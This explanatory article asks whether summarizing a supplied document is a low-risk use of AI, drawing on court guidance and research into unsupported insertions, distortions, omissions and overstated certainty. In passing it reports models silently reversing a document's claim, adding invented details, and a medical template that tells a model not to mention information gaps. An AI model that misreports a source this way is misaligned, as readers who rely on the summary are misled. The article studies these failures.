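# Is Summarizing a Supplied Document a Low-Risk Use of AI?

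## What the advice says and what a faithful summary is

Grounded summarization means condensing a text that a user supplies to an AI model into a summary that may contain only what the text supports. The text, or source, can be a contract, a meeting transcript, a patient's record or a whole folder of documents. People mostly do this with large language models, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model takes the instruction and the source as input, then predicts the summary one word, or piece of a word, at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. What the model learned in training also shapes these predictions, so nothing in the process by itself confines the summary to the source.

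Language models have a reputation for inventing facts, quotations and references when they answer from what they learned in training. Summarizing has a better reputation, and courts and AI developers commonly recommend working from a supplied text as one of the safer ways to use language models.

### The advice and its two readings

The plainest version of the advice comes from the U.S. National Center for State Courts. Its *Guidance for implementing AI in courts* recommends that courts begin with "low-risk tasks such as summarizing documents" and scale up later. The center also warns courts to assume that AI-generated content may contain errors or biases, and to keep a "human in the loop" to review it.

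Judges in England and Wales get more guarded advice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarizing large bodies of text under "Potentially useful tasks", with the note that "care needs to be taken to ensure the summary is accurate". It lists legal research among the tasks not recommended. But it also substantially limits the use of summaries by requiring that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A judge who follows this rule uses the summary as an aid to documents they also read, which is much safer than using it as a substitute.

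Developers of the models give more technical advice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, recommends telling the model to use only the documents provided. For long documents, it suggests having the model first copy out word-for-word quotes, then, after drafting, find a supporting quote for each claim and withdraw any claim that has none. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* warns that even the most advanced models sometimes produce text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context". When Google launched NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads, it wrote in *Introducing NotebookLM* that grounding the model in those documents "does seem to reduce the risk" of hallucinations, and told users always to check the answers against the original. OpenAI also recommended reference texts to reduce incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI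 releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*.

This advice can be read as a relative claim, that summarizing a supplied text is safer than asking a model to answer from memory, or as an absolute claim, that it is safe enough to need little checking. Anthropic and Google make only the relative claim, and both tell the user to verify.

But the absolute reading also has some official support. The Thomson Reuters Institute/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) sorts court uses of AI by risk and puts summarizing meetings in the lowest class, alongside the AI in ordinary word processors. That class needs only a "human-on-the-loop", someone who generally supervises the output. Legal research counts as moderate risk and needs a person to verify citations and accuracy. The guide is not quite consistent, though,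 because a checklist at the end has users confirm that they personally review and verify all AI-generated content before using it in court-related work, which is a far stricter standard than general supervision.

Six months later, the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) explained that meeting summaries belong in the lowest risk class because outputs in that class are typically administrative and "easily verifiable by a human with general oversight". The same document rates initial summaries of legal cases as moderate risk and requires someone to verify them. So the consortium rates a summary by what people will do with it, and does not treat summarizing as low-risk in itself. But meeting summaries are not always easy to verify. Someone who attended the meeting and remembers it can check the summary easily,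 but someone who asked for it because they missed the meeting would have to go through the transcript, and then the summary has saved them little.

The advice rests on two arguments. The model has the facts in front of it, so it has less need to rely on memory, and the user has the same facts and can compare the summary with them. Aalto University's course page *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* says that working from specific documents can improve grounding and make claims easier to check, but does not guarantee that the model will follow the instruction or that the documents are accurate.

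These are good arguments for the relative reading. The absolute reading also requires that the remaining errors are rare or minor and that users actually compare the summary with the document. The error rate has to be measured, and it depends heavily on whether one counts wrong statements or summaries with at least one wrong statement. People may well check less when they believe the task is safe. The Thomson Reuters Institute/NCSC AI Policy Consortium itself warns of a "natural tendency" to trust AI text too much because it looks polished.

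Answering a question after a web search is a different task because the system first has to find the right source, and that step can fail. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists technical problems, paywalls, and sites that block automated visitors among the causes. If the system finds the wrong pages, the answer will be bad even if the model reports them accurately. A user who supplies the document removes this step, but some document tools bring it back. With a large collection of files, they first pick out passages that seem relevant and pass only those to the model.

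### Faithful summaries and three kinds of error

A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it, whether or not the source is true. A faithful summary of a mistaken report therefore repeats the mistake. A reader can judge faithfulness by comparing the two texts, using only the knowledge needed to understand them, but judging whether the summary is true requires checking it against the world.

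A made-up case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a council officer has to decide whether a charity walk with two hundred people may cross a footbridge in late March, and asks an AI model to summarize this inspection report:

> An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 4 March. The timber deck is sound and needs no work this year. Two of the eight steel hangers are rusty, and the rust may have weakened them. The engineer recommends an ultrasonic test of both hangers by the end of April. Until the test is complete, no more than ten people should be on the bridge at once. The council has set aside £6,000 for repairs.

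The model returns this:

> An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 4 March after residents complained. The timber deck is sound, but rust has weakened two of the eight steel hangers. The engineer recommends an ultrasonic test of both hangers by the end of April. The council has set aside £6,000 for repairs.

The summary reads well and is mostly right, but nothing in the report supports its claim that residents complained. This is an unsupported insertion, a statement in the summary that has no basis in the source. Councils do inspect bridges after complaints, so the claim is plausible and a reader would probably not notice the error.

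The engineer wrote in the report only that rust may have weakened the hangers. The statement that it "has weakened" them is a distortion, which is a statement that comes from the source but changes its meaning. A distortion can change the certainty, as this one does, or the scope (all eight hangers instead of two), the severity, or who said what.

The summary also leaves out the limit of ten people. An omission is a detail missing from the summary that was in the source and that the reader needed for the purpose at hand. For this officer, the limit is the most important sentence in the report. Dropping the remark that the deck needs no work this year is not an error, because a summary has to leave things out and the decision about the walk does not depend on that remark. Unlike insertion and distortion, omission depends on the reader. An accountant who wanted to know about the repair budget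 would not have needed the limit of ten.

The errors also differ in how hard they are to find. The officer can catch the distortion by looking up the sentence on the hangers and comparing two verbs. She has to read the whole report to be sure that the complaints have no basis in it or to find the missing limit, and nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for the limit.

A summary can omit information and still be faithful in the strict sense. If the summary left out the complaints and restored "may have", the report would support every statement in it, but the officer might still send two hundred people across the bridge. Researchers differ on whether to count omissions as unfaithful. The taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) counts "Baseless Information" and contradicting or misreading the input as faithfulness errors, but counts "Information Omission" as one only when the task calls for a complete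 account. Other studies label each sentence of a summary as supported or unsupported. This method cannot detect an omission because there is no sentence to label.

Much of the research literature uses the word "hallucination" for insertions, and often for distortions too. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "intrinsic" hallucination, which misrepresents information in the source, from "extrinsic" hallucination, which adds information that can't be inferred from it. These roughly correspond to distortion and insertion. The terms have since shifted. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data, so both kinds of error in a summary now count as intrinsic.

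### Why a true addition still counts

The hardest cases are true statements that the source does not support. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a model asked where they took place according to the document answers Paris. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a more ordinary example, in which the input gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model gives 1998. Both answers are true but unfaithful to the source, and they hide its errors from a user who is looking for them.

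In those examples the model contradicts the source, but perhaps more often it only adds to it. Maynez and colleagues discuss a news article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, which doesn't mention the year of the election. One model's summary correctly gave it as 2016, and so did the BBC journalist's own summary. The researchers favored allowing such additions when they are true and improve the summary. They pointed out that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game, but they also reported that the field had no consensus on whether to allow additions. In their own study of summaries of 500 BBC articles, more than 90% of the additions were wrong. That figure is for 2020 models and is no guide to present ones, which have far more correct background knowledge to add.

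Their position fits grounded summarization badly, though it is reasonable for a reader who just wants to understand the news. In the footbridge example, suppose residents really had complained. If the officer relies on the summary and tells a committee that the engineer's report mentions complaints, she is still wrong, because the report doesn't mention them. People who ask for a summary of a document usually go on to make claims about that document, and in a court file or a patient's record it can matter a great deal who recorded something and where.

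True additions also weaken the safeguard on which the advice rests. By comparing the summary with the report, the officer can tell that the complaints aren't in the report, but not whether anyone complained. To tell a true addition from a false one, she would have to investigate, which is the work that supplying the document was meant to spare her. A user who wants background can ask for it separately.

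The strict rule still has an unclear boundary, because every reader brings some knowledge to a text. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) try to define that boundary using logic. Let *D* be the source, *E* knowledge of the world outside it, and *s* a sentence in the summary. Knowledge of the language counts as part of reading *D*.

- If *D* implies *s*, the sentence is supported.
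- If *D* implies that *s* is false, the sentence is contradicting.
- If *D* does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do, the sentence is "Out-Dependent".
- If *D* does not rule *s* out, and even *D* and *E* together do not imply it, the sentence is fabricated.

Their example of an Out-Dependent sentence comes from an article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf would call that a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers would have to look it up.

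These categories do not exactly match insertion and distortion. "Rust has weakened the hangers" neither contradicts nor follows from "rust may have weakened them", so under this scheme it would count as fabricated, along with the residents' complaints. A high share of fabricated sentences in such a study therefore need not mean that the models made things up from nothing.

Ding and colleagues labeled 2,044 sentences from summaries by a mix of models, some of them small or old even at the time and GPT-5 among the newest. About 15% of the sentences contradicted the source or were fabricated. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, so counting true additions as errors raises the error rate per sentence from about 15% to about 24%.

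## How unsupported statements get into a summary

At each step in summarizing a source *D*, a model computes a probability for every possible next word:

*P*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁, *D*, *R*; θ)

Here *w*ₜ is the next word, *w*₁ to *w*ₜ₋₁ are the words of the summary so far, *R* is the user's request, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers learned in training. A request to use only the document makes unsupported words less likely, often much less likely, but not impossible.

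Suppose the model writing the footbridge summary has produced "An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 4 March". A full stop is likely to come next, but so is "after", because news stories and council minutes often give the reason for an inspection. Most assistants choose the next word at random, weighted by probability, so "after" will sometimes appear even when the full stop is more likely. The model then has to give a reason. The inspection report contains none, so the model supplies one based on patterns from training, which favor something like "residents complained".

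When the source states something explicitly, such as a date, the summary usually follows it. Patterns the model learned in training have more influence where the source is silent, where it is vague ("soon" might become "within a month"), and where it says something that few similar texts say.

### What the systems of 2020 learned to do

Early neural summarizers added content partly because the summaries they were trained on did. Maynez and colleagues studied systems trained on about 204,000 BBC articles, using each article's introductory sentence, written by its journalist, as the summary. Journalists often put facts in that sentence that they did not repeat in the rest of the article. Training adjusted the systems' parameters to make each word of those sentences as probable as possible, which does not in itself reward faithfulness to the article.

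In the study, three annotators checked one-sentence summaries by four systems. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one of the same words as unsupported. By that measure, 73.1% to 79.3% of summaries had unsupported content, depending on the system, as did 76.9% of those written by journalists. A system that perfectly imitated the journalists' summaries it learned from would therefore have included unsupported content about three-quarters of the time.

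The journalists had reported the stories, so the information they added was presumably true. The systems learned to add information without having that knowledge. They also misrepresented the article's contents in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists. Of the four systems, the one with a mechanism for copying words from the article made the fewest additions but the most misrepresentations.

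Developers now train models on far more text and then train them to follow instructions, so a model no longer has to learn what a summary is from the openings of news stories. Maynez and colleagues saw an early benefit of broad training. The one system they checked that started from a pretrained language model produced faithful summaries most often, but only 26.9% of the time.

Recent models do far better on simple cases. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, on writing one-sentence summaries of documents averaging 264 words. When a document's main claim agreed with established knowledge, the summaries nearly always reported it unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so 97.1% of the time. These results are not directly comparable with the 2020 figures, because the test checked only whether the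 summary preserved the main claim, and a summary could pass with an invented detail elsewhere in the sentence.

### When the source contradicts what the model learned

It is hard to tell whether a word in a summary came from the source or from a learned pattern, but experimenters can separate the two by supplying a document that contradicts what the model learned.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer from the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models told to answer only from a document followed it 95% to 99% of the time, and none stuck to its learned answer in the remaining cases. These results are good evidence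 for the relative reading of the advice. When the source states a fact plainly and the request concerns that fact, current models rarely replace it with something from memory.

The source loses some of this advantage when the model's own answer is also in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata first recorded each model's answer to the question alone, placed it in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and then presented the false sentence as a new source. Claude now followed the source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Models were less likely to follow the source when it contradicted well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the best known. Someone who discusses a topic with an assistant before pasting in a document to summarize may create a similar situation.

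Older experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned. In a 2021 experiment, models kept their learned answers about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 one they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the documents. The 2021 experiment swapped one name in a real passage and left the other details pointing to the original, whereas the 2024 experiment used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The models differed too, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. If it is right, a model is more likely to override one odd fact in an otherwise familiar text than the facts in a text that is unusual throughout.

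Answering a question about one sentence is easier than summarizing. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents, each pair identical except for the central claim. For example, one document might report that infants should sleep on their backs and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. Models were 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points less faithful to a document when its claim contradicted what they had learned. The gap was close to zero on contested questions, where the models had no settled answer.

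The largest gap belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarized 66.7% of the contradicting documents faithfully. This figure overstates the problem because the study counted refusals as unfaithful, although they mislead nobody, and Claude refused to summarize nearly half of the documents with false or offensive claims on safety-related subjects. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, more often reversed the claim without saying so. It did this in 46.9% of such cases after preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of responses and train it to favor the better one, compared with 6.2% before. Learned patterns evidently include habits of caution as well as facts. Asking for reasoning before the summary did not reliably help either, and for Llama 3.1 70B it widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

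These documents were an extreme test because each presented its claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models reversed the claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses, but they often softened it.

A model can also rely on its training instead of the document when a summary has to draw a conclusion. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested models on problems that required combining new facts in the text with facts from training, and found that the models often used only the facts from training. For example, if a contract defines Saturday as a business day, a model working out a deadline would have to combine that definition with the calendar, but it might count only Monday to Friday.

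In most of the errors in these experiments, the model distorted information in the source rather than inserting something new. But if learned patterns sometimes override an explicit statement, they should influence the output more easily where the source doesn't cover a point.

### Requests that presuppose an answer

Users often ask, without realizing it, for things the source does not contain. Suppose a parents' committee meets online to plan a school trip. Priya offers to book a coach. Someone says the coach company's insurance needs checking, but nobody volunteers to do it. The organizer gives the transcript to an AI model and asks for a table of action items, with a task, a name and a deadline in every row. The transcript contains no name or deadline for the insurance check. The model could leave those two cells empty, but most finished tables of this kind have no empty cells, so it may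 fill them with something typical, such as "Priya, by Friday".

Some professional templates encourage the same error. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) includes the template for a tool that drafts medical notes from transcripts of remote appointments. For the history of the illness, the template requires an "extremely detailed and thorough" note and includes the instruction "Don't mention any gaps in information or express uncertainty." If the conversation has gaps, a model can hardly follow both instructions without filling those gaps. The template is much stricter about the treatment plan, which may include only items stated explicitly in the transcript. The prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) forbids stock phrases such as "follow-up in N weeks" unless the conversation covered them. Such restrictions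 show what kind of insertion the developers expected, but not how often it happens.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave models 250 sets of documents and asked for a summary of a topic that was related to each set but not discussed in it. They told the models to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79.35% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but still wrote one in about 29% of the news cases.

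All these models are now old. The study also counted every such summary as a failure without checking its content, and some may have contained real but irrelevant facts from the documents. On the other hand, the study explicitly allowed the models to report that they had found nothing, which many everyday requests do not do.

The more recent *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions were about things that none of the documents mentioned, or about details missing from a particular document. With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model, GLM 4.5, made up an answer to 1.19% of these questions at its most favorable setting. Most of the other leading models did so about 5%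 to 7% of the time, and the median model about 25%.

In the same test, a model's skill at finding facts in the documents was a poor guide to how often it invented missing ones. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air scored 90.2% and 91.5% at finding facts that the documents contained, but Llama invented answers to 49.5% of the questions about missing information, and GLM to 3.4%. This weakens the argument that a model supplied with the facts is unlikely to invent others.

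### Longer inputs, temperature and several documents

Roig repeated the test with more text. The figures below are the percentage of questions about missing information for which each model, at its best setting, invented an answer.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
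| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | not tested |

The rate rose with length for most models, though by very different amounts, and fell for a few weak ones. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had rates of at least 10%, but GLM 4.5 was not tested at that length. GLM 4.6 did much worse on long inputs, which suggests that good results on short documents may not hold for long ones, even when the developer says the model accepts inputs of that length.

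Temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words, mattered much less. In 53% of Roig's combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature gave fewer invented answers than zero, which users often choose in the hope of more factual answers. This makes sense if insertions come from learned patterns, because at zero the model always writes the most likely word, and that word can be unsupported. At long lengths, temperature zero also made some models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly.

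Every question in that part of Roig's test asked for something missing from the document, whereas someone who simply asks for a summary lets the model choose what to write about. The percentages therefore do not estimate how many summaries contain an insertion. Roig also warns that rates may differ for summarization, and did not test GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The results apply best to requests that name their contents in advance, such as "summarize what the report says about flood risk" or a template with fixed fields. The model's task is then nearly the same as in the test, and in a longer document it has more text to search before it can correctly report that something is missing.

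Summarizing several documents at once has a reputation for causing errors, partly because of a study by Belem and colleagues. They gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations, each about 750 words long, and asked for bullet points on one topic. Their main finding was that up to 75% of the content was hallucinated, but they counted any bullet point that didn't match a prepared list of correct ones as hallucinated. When they examined more than 700 bullet points from two-document sets by hand, they found that most errors were off topic, redundant or too general to be useful. In the news summaries, fabrications made up between 0% and 9% of each model's errors.

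Going from two documents to ten changed the share of hallucinated points by only about five percentage points for most models. The tendency to write about topics absent from the documents did rise as more documents were added.

When models were asked for points on which several documents agree, the share of hallucinated points rose by about 10 percentage points on average for news articles. Most errors in the hand-checked sample were points that not all the documents shared. Such a point can be accurate for one document and still lead the reader to believe that the other documents support it. This would matter a good deal to someone comparing two witnesses' accounts.

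### The end of a long summary

Unsupported statements can become more common toward the end of a summary. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarize texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, at lengths of up to 30% of the original. They broke each sentence of the summaries into small factual claims and used another model to score how well the source supported each claim, from 0 to 1. For texts of 8,000 tokens, the summaries by Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Scores for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also declined toward the end, and the decline was steeper in long summaries than in short ones. Mistral 7B showed no consistent drop.

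One possible reason, based on the formula at the start of this section, is that the next word depends more and more on the model's own text as the summary grows. Yang and colleagues looked for this in the models' attention weights, which set how much each earlier word counts toward the next. In Llama, the weight on the summary's own text was nearly four times as high for the final sentence as for the first or middle one. In Mistral, it stayed about level. These results fit the explanation, but they are a correlation in two models.

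The scoring may exaggerate the drop in accuracy at the end of summaries. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several parts of the document could score low. But the scoring method is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because summaries written by people did not show the same drop when Yang and colleagues scored them the same way. Belem and colleagues also found that later bullet points were less accurate, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with a general "takeaway". Writing the summary in pieces seems to help. When Yang and colleagues had Llama summarize sections separately and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth of the summary and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

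### When a plausible addition does harm

Many insertions are harmless. If the summary of the parents' meeting adds that York is in the north of England, no parent will be worse off, even if the transcript doesn't support the statement. Maynez and colleagues favored allowing this kind of background knowledge, and the benchmark FaithBench has a "benign" label for additions that readers would accept.

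"Priya, by Friday" looks as ordinary as the remark about York. The parents who read it will assume somebody is dealing with the insurance, but nobody is. Priya may never open the summary, since she was at the meeting and remembers what she agreed to do. If that cell in the table had been left empty, somebody would probably have asked for a volunteer.

The addition is also a reasonable guess. In many committees, whoever books the coach does check the insurance, so a model is likely to write it and a reader is likely to believe it. But such a guess fails when a case is unusual, and people often read a document to find out whether it is. Someone who summarizes a pile of leaflets to look for dangerous advice needs to know that one of them contains advice to put infants to sleep on their stomachs. If the summary silently substituted the standard advice, it would be medically correct, but the leaflet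 would stay in circulation because the reader wouldn't know it was dangerous.

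## How summaries change the meaning of what the source says

The easiest way to shorten a sentence is to cut words it doesn't need grammatically. Suppose a council report on a swimming pool contains the sentence "In January, most of the swimmers over 60 who answered our survey found the small pool too cold." A model can shorten this to "Swimmers find the small pool too cold," which is still grammatical but leaves out the month, the age group, the survey and the word "most." Each cut makes the claim broader, and a manager who reads only the summary might pay to heat the pool all year for everyone.

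Summaries omit qualifiers, conditions, dates and speakers first because the main claim reads well without them, but losing them can distort that claim. The table below shows the main forms of distortion, using other sentences that might appear in the pool report.

| Form | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | Children under eight must swim with an adult after 5 pm. | Children must swim with an adult. |
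| Lost hedging | The leak may come from the old filter. | The leak comes from the old filter. |
| Changed severity or number | Two of the six pumps have slight corrosion. | The six pumps have corrosion. |
| Reversed negation | The tests did not rule out a leak under the deep end. | The tests ruled out a leak under the deep end. |
| Wrong speaker | Ms. Shah said the contractor blamed the council for the delay. | Ms. Shah blamed the council for the delay. |
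| Opinion given as fact | Ms. Shah said the roof would last another ten years. | The roof will last another ten years. |
| Unstated relation | Prices rose in May. Attendance fell in June. | The price rise reduced attendance. |

Every summary in the table is shorter than its source, but shortening can't explain all the distortions. A model saves no space by changing "moderate" to "severe" in a heart diagnosis or by altering a broadcaster's quotation.

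Real summaries also attach facts to the wrong person or connect them incorrectly. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that the fighter José Aldo is about to defend his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The summary calls it McGregor's eighth defense. In another article, golfers hit five holes-in-one in a day, equaling a record from 2002. Camilo Villegas hit two of the five, and the summary wrongly credits his two with tying the record.

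### Broader claims in summaries of research

Research papers are a good test of whether summaries preserve the scope of a claim, because researchers often limit their claims to the people, doses and periods they studied. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts. Half the abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*.

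Two researchers coded a text as "generalized" if its statement of the results had at least one of these features:

- a generic claim about a whole category, with no indication of how many members it covers ("parental warmth is protective")
- the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something, as opposed to a description of what happened

A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the earlier coding. The researchers checked whether each summary made a broader claim than its source, not whether that claim was true.

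All ten models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries had generalized conclusions, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table lists the four older models first.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
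|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy backfired for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. A third prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

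Their conclusion that newer models tend to do worse is only partly right. The number of generalized conclusions rose from 51 to 89 for Llama and from 19 to 40 for Claude, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, and with a plain request DeepSeek did slightly better than Llama 2. They also correctly report that the difference between Claude's summaries and the abstracts was not statistically significant, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts. Temperature made little difference to invented answers in Roig's test, but here setting it to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

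Peters and Chin-Yee compared 600 summaries of full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new studies for other clinicians. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so a writer can shorten a paper a great deal without broadening its claims. But the experts' summaries are a demanding standard, since a university press office might well exaggerate more. The comparison did not include Claude.

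The coding treats trivial and serious changes alike. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", which counted as an overgeneralization even though it would mislead few readers. Another abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in this group. The summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and adds a claim about safety that the abstract's conclusion did not make.

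In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that abstracts are unusually cautious, that scientists generalize much more freely in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. This is a fair objection to treating every counted case as an error, but it is weaker when someone supplies a paper to learn what it found, because interpretation helps that reader only if they can tell it apart from the findings. Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same generalizations. Newer models may have improved, but a test on one article is far too little evidence to show it.

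Summaries may drop qualifiers partly because of how models assess broad claims. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, as more credible than laypeople or experts did. A model that overrates the credibility of "the drug works" may be less likely to keep "in this trial, over 26 weeks".

### Changes in certainty and tone

A doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" may order another scan, while one who reads "pneumonia" may start treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether summaries preserve this difference. They used a program to find 9,184 phrases, such as "no evidence of", "likely" and "cannot exclude", that showed how sure the writers of 1,200 clinical documents were of their findings. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b summarize the documents for a clinician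 taking over the patient's care.

The summaries mentioned about half of the findings. When they mentioned one, they kept the original degree of certainty only 43% to 46% of the time. In another 38% to 42% of cases they stated the finding without any qualifying words, and in about 2% they made it less certain. These figures are rough because more than a third of the phrases were firm denials rather than hedges, and because the program correctly identified both the phrase and the finding 82% of the time in a sample that two reviewers checked.

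Telling the models to keep hedged statements hedged raised the share they preserved to between 56% and 63%. This instruction may have helped where Peters and Chin-Yee's request backfired because it named the error to avoid, while theirs mentioned only inaccuracies in general, but the studies also used different models and measures. Trouble understanding hedges apparently doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini single phrases and asked how certain each one was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time.

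Models also make findings sound more certain when they aren't asked to shorten the text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, and used another model to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Asking for the style of *The New York Times* raised the rate of change to about 75% for two models, partly because they replaced cautious verbs with ones like "discovered".

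Compression is only part of the cause. Earlier research suggests that people exaggerate around 30% of scientific findings when they report them in the media, and models have learned from a lot of this writing. Repeated paraphrasing can also increase the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which is a reason not to summarize a summary.

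Summaries can also change a source's tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models, all small or old, summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labeled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. These changes were mostly small, since nearly all were to or from neutral. Interviews moved between negative and neutral in both directions, and favorable reviews tended to become neutral. At most 4% of any model's summaries switched from positive to negative or the reverse. A shop that reads summaries of its reviews could still underestimate how much customers like a product.

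In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied framing, the way a text steers interpretation through what it emphasizes and leaves out. They found that news summaries by 27 models often had more framing than summaries written by people, with elevated rates in science and public health. They measured only whether a summary had framing, so their results do not show how often a model changed an article's framing.

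### Where paraphrase ends

People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning of its source. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had professional linguists examine 770 sentences from meeting summaries. In 131 of them (17%), the linguists found an ambiguity that could make the sentence faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another.

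The paper illustrates the problem with examples from news summaries. In one, the source says that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". They probably did, but they might have used a rope. Another summary turns a "converted trawler" into a "fishing boat", which is right if the term describes the type of vessel but wrong if it describes its current use. A third refers to Donald Trump's "comments on climate change and Brexit". Some readers will think he commented on both, while others will read Brexit as a separate item.

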